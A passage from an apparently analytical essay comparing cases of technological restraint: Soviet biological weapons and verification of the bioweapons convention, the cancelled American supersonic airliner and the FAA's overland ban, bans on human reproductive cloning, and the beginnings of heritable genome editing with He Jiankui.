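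The Soviet violation of the treaty was almost total and lasted nearly two decades. It supports the argument that bans on easily hidden technologies restrain only the countries that comply. The American judgment that the United States would lose little by giving up the weapons alone also held up, because the Soviets never used theirs against the West, perhaps partly through luck, and could not deter anyone with an arsenal they kept secret.

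The weapons would have been hard to use in any case. According to *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), which discusses a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the Soviets had no strategic means of delivering them to the United States, and an attempt to fit them to intercontinental missiles failed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said, however, that missiles were to carry anthrax and other agents to American cities. This disagreement is a reason to treat his account with care.

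### Whether Moscow thought the Americans were cheating

Nixon's decision had unintended consequences, some of which *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines. The most serious was the Soviet reaction. Many in the Soviet programme did not believe the announcement. Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. By his account, he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites and found no weapons programme.

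American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme, apparently using double agents such as Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. The campaign was cancelled in the early 1970s, when arms talks were under way, but Washington could not undo the deception, because Moscow would hardly have believed an announcement that the reports were false.

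Like the false report in the example of the ten laboratories, the deception persuaded one competitor that another was still building. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports the two historians' most specific finding, that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

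Actual American conduct also gave grounds for suspicion. Nixon's orders allowed research into offensive uses of germs where defence required it, and an outsider can't easily tell whether such research is meant for defence or attack. The Central Intelligence Agency also kept a small illicit stock of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks revelations of this kind probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. But a Senate committee exposed the stock only in 1975, when the new programme was already well under way, so the news could have helped to sustain it but not to start it.

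Other evidence suggests that alleged American cheating was a pretext. Leitenberg testified in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that Moscow began accusing the United States of using biological weapons in 1949 and fabricated every accusation. Moscow was also reluctant to accept inspections, which a government that sincerely feared a hidden American programme should have wanted. This reluctance is weak evidence, however, because Moscow would have had to admit inspectors to its own laboratories.

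Some Soviet scientists had their own reason to support a biological weapons programme, whether or not the United States had one. Military money would help Soviet biology catch up with the West. The field had fallen far behind because of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. Igor Domaradsky, a scientist in the programme, described in his memoirs how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that molecular biology could produce new weapons.

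The Soviet leaders seem to have secretly decided to build the new programme between 1969 and 1971, before the treaty was signed, so they were not reacting to American cheating under it. But the deception had started by then and could have influenced them. Historians have little direct evidence of what the leaders thought, and Russia has kept its military biological laboratories closed to outsiders. Most likely, many who worked in the programme sincerely believed the claim about the Americans, which was also convenient for those who ran it. The claim probably made the programme larger, but the Soviet Union would probably have had one without it.

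### Talks on verification

After the Soviet programme became known, the convention's members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that provided for declarations and visits to laboratories. George W. Bush's administration rejected it in July 2001. By Wampler's account, the administration doubted the protocol could verify compliance and feared it would put American defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk.

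Meselson, who took part in one round of the talks, blames the American pharmaceutical industry's trade association, which he says opposed inspections without asking the companies. Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him that Merck would have welcomed inspections because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories, not its factories. Vagelos's point is a better reply to the commercial objection than to the military ones.

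Mutual suspicion continued after the Cold War. In *An Interview with Matthew S. Meselson* (2007), Meselson warned that secrecy in American biodefence was leading many people to think that the United States was developing new biological agents. He called this "a kind of psychological proliferation". Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia still had parts of an offensive programme.

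In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including through verification, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. The group was still meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports a message to that session from Secretary-General António Guterres. He said that the convention had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but that it still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow scientific developments, while AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain.

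The convention now binds 189 countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Meselson thinks even an unverified treaty is useful, for a reason he learned from a former Soviet negotiator. When officials meet to consider a secret weapons programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other governments find out, and a head of state caught lying about a treaty loses the trust needed for every other negotiation. The Soviet leaders evidently accepted that risk. Meselson would also like a verification protocol, but only a convincing one, because one that critics could show to be useless might persuade governments that cheating is easy.

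## The cancelled American supersonic airliner

In March 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner on which the government had spent eight years and close to a billion dollars. Supporters of the project had said throughout that if Americans did not build one, others would. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 had first flown in December 1968 and the Anglo-French Concorde in March 1969, but Congress still ended the project. The later history of both aircraft gives a good idea of what the United States lost by cancelling its own.

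### Kennedy's answer to Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to develop Concorde together. The encyclopedia entry *Supersonic Transport* describes an American government anxious not to fall behind Europe, as it had with the first jet airliners. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA), warned President Kennedy that the country could lose 50,000 jobs. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him writing in 1963 that without a supersonic transport the nation would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world". The department wanted a safe aircraft that could cover its costs, and advised against rushing the work just to win a race.

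On 5 June 1963 Kennedy told graduates of the Air Force Academy that the government would help industry develop a supersonic transport "superior to that being built in any other country". Pan Am had announced the day before that it was taking options on six Concordes. Time magazine assumed that this had triggered Kennedy's announcement, which was missing from the text his staff had issued in advance. But Kennedy privately complained to his Treasury secretary that Pan Am's president "knew we were about to go ahead", and that the passage was already in his speech, according to IrishCentral. This suggests that Pan Am's announcement affected the timing at most.

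His private remarks suggest that competition was still his real motive. He worried that hundreds of millions of dollars would leave the country to pay for foreign aircraft. HistoryNet quotes him as saying of the French president, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle."

The wish to beat Concorde also made the aircraft harder to build. The government asked for an aircraft with 300 seats that could fly at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound, while Concorde would carry about 100 people at twice the speed of sound. Heat from air friction at the higher speed weakens aluminium, so the American aircraft needed titanium. Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with a proposal for wings that swung back in flight, but the mechanism weighed too much, and the company had to start again with a fixed wing in 1968.

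### The forecast of 500 aircraft

In 1967 the FAA forecast that airlines would buy 500 of the American aircraft by 1990 even if they could not fly them supersonically over land, and more than twice as many if they could. The government was paying most of the development costs and expected to recover them through a royalty on each sale, breaking even at about the 300th aircraft. Twenty-six airlines had reserved 122 places in the production queue by late 1969, but they had paid only a small part of the price.

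Boeing seems to have believed in the supersonic future too. A company's design decisions are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements to Congress, and the design of the 747 reflects this belief. Boeing's engineers expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, leaving the 747s to carry cargo, so they put the cockpit above the main deck to let freight be loaded through the nose.

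In 1969 President Nixon asked a committee of officials to review the programme. Most of them opposed continuing, but he went ahead. In September he announced that the supersonic transport was going to be built, and that the question was whether the world's passengers would fly in American ones or in those of other nations. The first part of the announcement was a flat claim and the second was a rival claim. Both rival aircraft had already flown, so his prediction was essentially that large numbers of people would fly in them, and his own officials had given him reasons to doubt that.

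### The boom, the subsidy and the ozone layer

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge on their way down, and people on the ground hear them as a crack like thunder. In 1964 the FAA had military jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether the public would tolerate the noise. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) puts the total at 1,253 booms. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. Although the other responses could reassure promoters, a quarter of everyone living under the main U.S. air routes would have been a large number of angry voters.

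William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. The league bought newspaper advertisements, supplied journalists with figures and published a paperback handbook. The boom was a good issue for opponents facing the claim that foreign rivals would build a supersonic airliner anyway, because they could win on it whatever Europe did. A Concorde over Ohio would be about as loud as Boeing's supersonic airliner, and the United States could close its skies to both. Officials responded by promising that the American aircraft would not fly supersonically over land, and in 1970 the FAA proposed a rule to that effect.

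Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin attacked the subsidy. He asked why ordinary taxpayers should pay to save rich travellers a few hours when Boeing and the airlines would not risk enough of their own money to build the aircraft. In 1970 a group of prominent economists opposed the programme, including Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman, who usually disagreed. Friedman argued that if the aircraft was worth building, Boeing would find it profitable to build it without public money.

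A rough calculation shows why they doubted the forecasts. If a supersonic flight saved four hours on an Atlantic crossing but cost $100 more than a 747, only passengers who valued their time at more than $25 an hour, or whose employers did, would pay the difference. A passenger earning $20,000 a year, a high salary in 1970, made about $10 an hour and would take the 747. The FAA's forecast of 500 sales therefore depended on the assumed fare and value of time, and a small change in either could remove most of the market.

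The ozone argument came late and may have changed a few votes, but the campaign against the airliner had nearly won without it. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a congressional committee that water vapour from a large supersonic fleet would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra cases of skin cancer a year. A congressman ridiculed him for his interest in flying saucers. That August, after Congress had voted, the chemist Harold Johnston published a more serious version of the argument, about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Scientists' estimates of the damage changed repeatedly over the next decade.

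The Senate first refused the money in December 1970, by 52 votes to 41, and a compromise kept the programme going until the end of March. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end it, and the Senate agreed six days later by 51 to 46. In May the House narrowly voted to revive the aircraft. Boeing then said that restarting would cost at least another half a billion dollars, and the Senate refused again, by 58 to 37.

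Mel Horwitch's *Clipped Wings* (1982), the main account of the conflict, describes promoters who treated the programme as a technical and commercial undertaking and were slow to recognise it as a political one. The closeness of the votes also suggests that the rival claim still persuaded many members. Six House members changing sides would have reversed the result in March. The claim was at its most believable then, with two foreign aircraft already flying. It still fell short, probably because its proponents could warn only of lost sales, jobs and prestige, whereas McMahon had been able to warn Truman of a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

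### What the rivals won

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976. British Airways and Air France flew seven each, and no other airline bought one. In 1962 the British and French governments had expected development to cost roughly £150 million to £170 million. By the time the aircraft entered service they had spent well over £1 billion, and they recovered very little of it. The Soviet Tu-144 did worse, since one crashed at the Paris air show in 1973 and Aeroflot carried passengers on it for only about seven months, on one route between Moscow and Alma-Ata.

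Jalopnik's *President Kennedy's Pursuit For A Supersonic Airliner Was Doomed From The Start* ranks the United States worse than last in this race because it never finished. But the country did better commercially than either of the others, because long-distance passengers stayed with subsonic jets, above all the 747, of which Boeing sold more than 1,500. Halaby and Nixon correctly predicted that others would build supersonic airliners, but they also expected those builders to take the market, which did not happen. Anyone who justifies a project by saying that rivals will build the technology is making both predictions, and the people who did so here gave much attention only to the first.

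In terms of the game described earlier, the United States turned out to be better off holding back alone than building, as Nixon had judged it would be with biological weapons. But Nixon wanted to build the airliner, and Congress had to overrule him.

The result is an imperfect test, because the Boeing aircraft would have carried more than twice as many people as Concorde and might have had lower costs per seat. But the Boeing would have entered service in the late 1970s, after oil prices had quadrupled, and Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying around four times as many passengers.

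### Whether economics alone would have ended it

One view is that Congress cancelled an airliner that would have failed anyway. The timing of Concorde's lost sales supports this. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, before the oil crisis and a few months before the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, and other airlines followed. The airlines had reason to expect the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970, but the FAA's forecast of 500 sales had already assumed no supersonic flights over land.

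The ban reduced Concorde's market, which was already small. It ruled out supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles, and when the American airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, it had to keep them just below the speed of sound. Concorde also lacked the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. Airlines could fly it at full speed over the Atlantic, but even so only two airlines, both state-owned, bought the aircraft.

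Concorde's development suggests that economics alone would not have stopped the American programme. A new British government wanted to abandon the aircraft in 1964, but the treaty with France had no clause allowing either side to leave, and ministers feared that France would take them to court. Both countries went on paying for another decade as the costs rose. Governments can keep funding an uneconomic technology for a long time if they want it for other reasons, and prestige was one of Halaby's reasons from the start. Economics would probably have kept the number of American supersonic airliners small, but it took the votes of 1971 to stop the government from paying for their development.

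### The ban over land and the plan to repeal it

In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, because of the limits of the technology at the time. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency had no objection to speed itself, but researchers could not identify a level of sonic boom that the public would accept, and nobody could reliably control or monitor booms, so a ban was the only safe rule. The agency said even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it provided a procedure for trying to prove it.

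On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. In the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), he blamed the old rules for "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries". This framed supersonic flight as a race, but there was little competition, since no country had a supersonic airliner in service and the only adversary that had ever operated one stopped carrying passengers on it in 1978. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that "decades of stifling regulations grounded progress", which is hard to reconcile with Concorde's failure to find buyers for routes over the sea.

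The deadline passed in early December 2025 with the ban still in force. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed to let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure of any boom at the surface is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot. Aerospace America points out that the proposed limit applies to pressure, not loudness or annoyance.

Pilots can meet such a limit today with a technique called Mach cutoff. Air is usually warmer near the ground, and sound travels faster in warm air. If an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves bend upwards as they descend into the warmer air and never reach the ground. The technique works only up to about Mach 1.3, depending on the weather, so the rule would permit overland flights faster than today's but much slower than Concorde's.

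The change was still not law in early December 2026, a year after the president's deadline. The FAA had taken public comments until August and had yet to write separate rules on noise at take-off and landing. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that a bill setting deadlines for repeal passed the House by voice vote in March and a Senate committee in July. The law firm also notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization does not expect to finish a worldwide noise standard until about 2031, and the FAA did not want to wait that long.

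### The aircraft that might use it

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, wants to sell an airliner called Overture that would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. Its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in early 2025 without an audible boom on the ground. In November 2026 the company ran the core of its engine for the first time (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Boom has had to design its own engine since Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other manufacturers declined to join, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026, *Повернення надзвукової авіації*). Boom hopes to test a complete engine in mid-2027. The core will first go into gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres, which should earn money before the airliner does.

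Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders, slightly more than the 122 places that airlines had reserved with Boeing by 1969. Boom's customers include United Airlines, whose chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that Boom would miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

NASA's experimental X-59 instead uses a long nose and unusual shape to keep the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a soft thump. It first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, according to Bartels (2026), in *NASA’s new supersonic plane notches key milestone*. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reports that by the end of October it had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53. NASA still has to measure the noise and then fly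 over towns to ask residents what they think, repeating the Oklahoma City experiment with a quieter aircraft. The FAA proposed to lift the ban before any of those surveys, but its interim rule covers flights whose booms barely reach the ground, so it doesn't depend on whether people would tolerate the thump.

### How long the ban outlasted its reason

The technical case for a total ban weakened well before anyone moved to repeal it. In 2012, NASA flew jets over rows of microphones in the California desert to measure where sonic booms fade out. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to modernise its supersonic rules, and in 2021 the agency simplified applications for test flights but kept the ban. It used NASA's work to choose its limit 14 years after the flights. For most of that time, no manufacturer had an airliner that needed the change. The FAA now lists "increased interest in civil supersonic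 flight" among its reasons for acting, alongside advances in technology.

The ban may also have lasted because it discouraged companies from designing aircraft that could have shown it was out of date. If so, its long life is weak evidence of how much demand there was for supersonic flight. This probably happened to some extent, since investors would rather back an aircraft that can cross the United States at full speed. But nobody built a successor to Concorde, even though its Atlantic routes remained open to one.

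The FAA's proposal would also keep the protection that people in Oklahoma City wanted. The agency intends to replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom noise that reaches the ground, so flying Concorde over Kansas at full speed would still be illegal. The agency could make this change because the 1973 rule recorded exactly which harm it was meant to prevent.

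## National bans on human reproductive cloning and the failed UN treaty

Supporters of the American supersonic airliner could point to two foreign aircraft already flying, but people who predicted a cloned child could point only to a cloned sheep. In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned the sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They removed the nucleus, which holds almost all the DNA, from another sheep's egg, and used electricity to fuse the egg with the ewe's cell and start it dividing. A surrogate mother carried the embryo.

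Biologists call this method somatic cell nuclear transfer. Reproductive cloning would use it to produce a child with nearly the same genes as the person who supplied the cell. In research cloning, which its supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo for a few days and then destroy it by removing its stem cells. Both begin with the same laboratory step, so it is hard to ban one without affecting the other.

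### Forecasts of a cloned child

Richard Seed's announcement of January 1998 was one of many claims that human cloning was coming. In his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*, the Princeton biologist Lee Silver had argued that neither governments nor scientists would control the use of cloning and related techniques, because the global market would prevail. Kurzweil (2001), in *Human Cloning is the Least of It*, had "no doubt" that human cloning would happen soon. Later in January 2001, a private group founded by the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori said it would clone a human being. *Cloned human planned 'by 2003'* (Kirby, 2001) reported that one member hoped for a baby within 12 to 24 months.

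*WIRED* put the subject on its cover in February 2001, with the prediction that someone would clone a human in the next 12 months. *(You)2* (Alexander 2001), the cover article, stated that human cloning "has become inevitable". Its central character was an anonymous molecular biologist who had never worked in cloning and hoped to copy a businessman's dead son. But some people who knew the field well agreed with him. Mark Sauer, a fertility doctor at Columbia University, thought that a good cell biologist could help clone an adult for $50,000 or $60,000. Michael Bishop, who ran the animal-cloning company Infigen, believed that somebody had already cloned a human. He said that everyone in an after-dinner conversation at a closed meeting of animal cloners thought so too.

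In December 2002 Antinori said that the first cloned child would be born in Serbia the following month. Later that month Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced that it had already produced the first cloned child, a girl called Eve, according to BioNews' *All about Eve*. At the press conference the company presented no mother, child or photograph, but promised DNA tests within about nine days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Clone Is Born, Company Claims*. Clonaid later claimed four more babies. The Center for Public Integrity found that Clonaid never proved any of these claims, and that its only evidence was a photograph it gave to the Brazilian press. Clonaid's chief executive, Brigitte Boisselier, later admitted under legal questioning that she had never seen the alleged clones, according to Memorial University's *The Raelian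 Movement & "CLOANAID"*.

Nobody has ever confirmed the birth of a cloned child. Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed, as Karpf notes.

### What governments did meanwhile

President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within days of the report on Dolly and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to study the matter. In June 1997 the commission concluded that trying to clone a child would be morally unacceptable for the time being, chiefly because it was unsafe. It recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

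Other governments went further. Germany had prohibited human cloning in 1990, before Dolly was born. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, wrote a protocol against creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Nineteen countries signed it on 12 January 1998, the day it opened for signature, and it took effect in March 2001. Japan made reproductive cloning a crime in 2000. By a common estimate, about 70 countries now prohibit it.

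The United States has never passed a federal ban, although almost nobody in Congress defended reproductive cloning. At a House hearing in June 2001, the senior Democrat, Sherrod Brown, said the question was how best to ban cloning, not whether to, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Subcommittee Examines Human Cloning*. Six weeks later the House passed a bill that would have banned research cloning too. According to *House Report 107-170*, the penalties were up to ten years in prison, and at least $1 million for anyone who profited. The Senate never passed the bill because neither supporters nor opponents of research cloning had enough votes. Several states passed bans. The Food and Drug Administration also claims authority over human cloning, but no court has tested that claim.

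### The argument that a ban would fail

*Human Cloning*, a January 2002 working paper by the staff of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, listed the arguments against legislation. One was that a ban "will not succeed". On this view, people would break the ban, in other countries if not in America, and the police could not watch every laboratory and clinic. If a woman became pregnant with a clone, the state would have no acceptable remedy, since few people would support a forced abortion.

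The President's Council on Bioethics responded in July 2002 with *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*. All 17 members favoured a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. They accepted that people might violate it, as with any prohibition, but wrote that "it could not be violated with impunity". They also valued the ban for its moral instruction and as a sign that a democracy could exercise some control over biotechnology. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect enforcement, since murder is illegal even though murders happen. The point about other countries is harder to answer this way, because an American law could do little to a clinic in Asia.

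The political scientist Francis Fukuyama testified to Congress in 2001 that opponents of a ban often argued that globalisation would let people sidestep national laws. He urged Congress to act anyway, to establish that a democratic community "has the power to control the pace and scope" of such technologies. The Washington Examiner's *For a Total Ban on Human Cloning* quotes his testimony.

The claim that a ban would be unenforceable is usually made against restraint, but it had more influence as an argument for a stricter ban. Many opponents of research cloning said that a law against implanting cloned embryos could not work if laboratories were free to make them, because companies could keep their embryos secret and a doctor could transfer one to a patient in private. They concluded that the law should prohibit cloned embryos altogether. It was this stricter ban that divided the country.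 The council also split, with seven members willing to allow research cloning under regulation, three in favor of a moratorium and seven in favor of a ban.

Leon Kass, who chaired the council, also used the language of inevitability to argue for restraint. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, an essay in The New Republic (2001), he wrote that "the train has already left the station". In the same essay, which he submitted to a House committee in support of the total ban, he called the ban the only real hope of preventing human cloning. In context, his sentence about the train is a warning about what will happen without a ban, though it reads as a flat claim when quoted alone.

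### Why the treaty failed

France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning in August 2001. They left out research cloning because they knew governments disagreed about it. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted a treaty that banned both, and by 2003 there were two rival drafts. In November of that year the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of the subject. A year later it gave up on a treaty and agreed to write a declaration.

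All the countries agreed that cloning babies should be banned, but the treaty failed because enough of them on each side preferred no treaty to the one the other side wanted. Supporters of a total ban thought that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would tacitly approve making embryos in order to destroy them. Countries such as Britain, which licensed research cloning, would not give up a line of medical research.

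On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the non-binding United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning. Of the 191 members, 84 voted for it, 34 voted against, 37 abstained and 36 were absent. The text calls on governments to outlaw all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life, wording that South Africa's delegate called deliberately ambiguous. According to the official summary of the debate (United Nations, 2005), China, India and France voted against the declaration but restated their opposition to reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate said countries still agreed unanimously that reproductive cloning should be banned. Britain blamed the failure to get a treaty on states that would not let others make their own decisions about research, and Costa Rica blamed a small group that rejected any mention of human life.

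None of the delegates in that summary argued against a treaty by claiming that cloning was unstoppable. France's delegate cited the threat of dangerous experiments as a reason for prohibition. The fear that a narrow ban would be unenforceable probably did some harm, since it gave supporters of a total ban a practical reason not to compromise. But most of them also thought it wrong to create embryos for research, and would have objected to that even if a narrow ban had been enforceable.

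### Whether the predictions produced the bans

Dolly was enough to start the first round of government restrictions, which began before the best-known predictions. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* dates Clinton's funding ban and the first bill in Congress to early March 1997, ten months before Seed's announcement. The Council of Europe's protocol opened for signature within a week of the publicity about Seed, but ministers had adopted the text the previous November.

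The announcements of 2001 more likely influenced events. The Center for Genetics and Society says the plans of Clonaid and Antinori's group received prominent coverage that winter, followed by cover stories in *WIRED*, *Time* and *The New York Times Magazine*, and then House hearings in March. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the committee responsible, cited "these announced experiments" as a reason for the country to confront the issue, according to Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Subcommittee Examines Human Cloning*. The General Assembly also expressed concern about reported attempts at human cloning when it opened the treaty talks that December.

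Britain is the clearest example of a quick ban. In November 2001 a court ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, and Antinori was soon talking of working in Britain. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks of the ruling. The ruling had created the gap in the law, but closing it became urgent because a doctor seemed ready to use it.

In each case politicians were reacting to named people with a plan and a date. There is little sign that the broader claim that science always finds a way swayed anyone for or against a ban. The announcements affected timing more than opinion, since most of these governments already opposed reproductive cloning. Like the warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons, they kept leaders' attention on the subject. That attention was enough to produce a ban in Britain, which already regulated embryo research and could add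 a short law. In Washington and at the UN it also forced a confrontation over research cloning, and the bans failed.

### Why no cloned child has appeared

National bans can't be the main reason that no cloned child has appeared. In 2001 Alexander listed Singapore, India, Russia and Brazil among the countries that had not outlawed human cloning research, and most American states had no ban either, yet none appeared in any of these places.

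Cloning was much harder than its promoters said. More than nine in ten attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals failed at the time, and many of the clones that survived to birth were deformed or soon died. Human cells proved difficult too. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk used more than 2,000 human eggs and then fabricated his results. A team in Oregon first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

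Low success rates alone might not have stopped people. Alexander pointed out that early in vitro fertilisation (IVF) also worked only about 5 per cent of the time, that doctors tried it on women without testing it on primates first, and that patients came anyway. But failed IVF usually means no pregnancy, while failed cloning in animals included late miscarriages and dying newborns, and put the surrogate mothers at risk. There is also no ethical way to find out whether cloning is safe for people, because that would mean experimenting on the first cloned children.

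Demand is harder to judge. Doctors told Alexander that infertile and bereaved people often asked them for clones, and Clonaid said that one couple would pay $500,000. These people had sought out a cloner, so their requests are weak evidence of wider demand. Most infertile couples could turn to IVF, donors or adoption. Still, some owners now pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog, so the wish to replace a lost companion is real. There were probably enough customers for a few attempts but too few to finance years of research.

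Stigma also discouraged attempts. Fertility specialists told Alexander that public hostility, more than the Food and Drug Administration, kept them from openly trying. Karpf adds that cloning a child would take a team of people willing to risk their careers, and that a university team would also have to deceive its ethics board. The bans may have deterred cloning more by confirming that hostility than by threatening prison. They helped ensure that those still openly pursuing it were people like Antinori and Clonaid, who had publicity but hadn't shown they could clone anyone.

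The technical barrier has fallen since then, but not far. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They transferred embryos to 63 surrogate mothers, which led to 28 pregnancies and four live births. The two infants cloned from foetal cells survived, but the two cloned from adult cells, which would normally be needed to copy a grown person, soon died. In 2019 the same institute reported five clones of a young gene-edited monkey, from 65 surrogates. In 2024 a Chinese team described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta, a common source of failure, with cells from an ordinary embryo. They used only seven surrogates, but produced just one healthy animal.

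A well-funded clinic might now be able to clone a child if it were willing to put dozens of women through failed pregnancies. The law matters more than it did in 2001, when hardly anyone could have cloned a child. For now, companies seem to have other aims. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that a New York company wants to reopen the question of editing the genes of human embryos.

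## Heritable genome editing

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, but at least three children have been born from gene-edited embryos. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the first two, twin girls, in November 2018. By then leading scientists had discussed for more than three years whether anyone should do this, and some assumed that someone eventually would.

### Edits that children inherit

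Most genome editing uses CRISPR, a tool that researchers developed in 2012. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of about 20 DNA letters, and the enzyme cuts the DNA there. The cell often makes a small mistake when it repairs the cut, which can disable the gene. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients who receive such treatments can still pass the faulty gene to their children. If scientists edit a newly fertilised egg instead, each cell division copies the change, so it can reach the whole body, including the cells that later make eggs or sperm. The child's descendants can then inherit it.

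Descendants can also inherit editing mistakes. The guide RNA sometimes leads the enzyme to a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere, where a cut might damage a gene that protects against cancer. Editing can also cause mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry a given edit, often because the enzyme kept working after the egg divided. Tests can miss both problems because embryologists can remove only a few cells without harming the embryo. If a fifth of an embryo's cells carried a harmful edit, a random sample of five would miss it about a third of the time. The sample also normally comes from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, so it may not match the cells that become the child.

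Most couples who fear passing on a genetic disease needn't take these risks, because a clinic can test their IVF embryos and transfer a healthy one. When both parents carry one faulty copy of a recessive gene, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the disease, so the chance that all of a couple's six embryos have it is about 1 in 4,000. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant disease gene, that chance is 1 in 64. Testing is no help to a few couples, such as two people with the same recessive disease, and it may fail those who produce very few embryos.

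### From "irresponsible" to "might be permitted"

In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, chair of a trade association, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and several colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. According to Medical Brief's *'Don't edit the human germ line' call*, the group feared a public backlash that would impede more responsible uses of the technology. A month later a Chinese team led by Huang Junjiu published the first study of edited human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

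That December an international summit in Washington accepted laboratory research but called it irresponsible to create a child from an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers didn't call for a ban. The US Congress went further the same month by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it has kept renewing that rule.

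In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict conditions. Among other things, the edit had to prevent a serious disease for which there was no reasonable alternative to editing, and produce a version of the gene that was already common and known to be harmless. The committee also required strict oversight and follow-up over generations. It said heritable editing was not yet ready to try in humans.

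MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* describes the committee's message as essentially that the technology was inevitable. That overstates it, since the committee said that trials might one day be acceptable, not that they would happen. But a scientist who wanted to proceed could now point to a list of conditions, whereas the 2015 summit had said no.

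### What He Jiankui said

One month after the committee reported, He Jiankui applied to a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee. He told the reviewers that the US Academies had "for the first time" approved editing human embryos to treat serious disease. The Academies had no power to approve such editing. He planned to recruit couples in which the husband had HIV and to disable CCR5 in their embryos. CCR5 is a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells.

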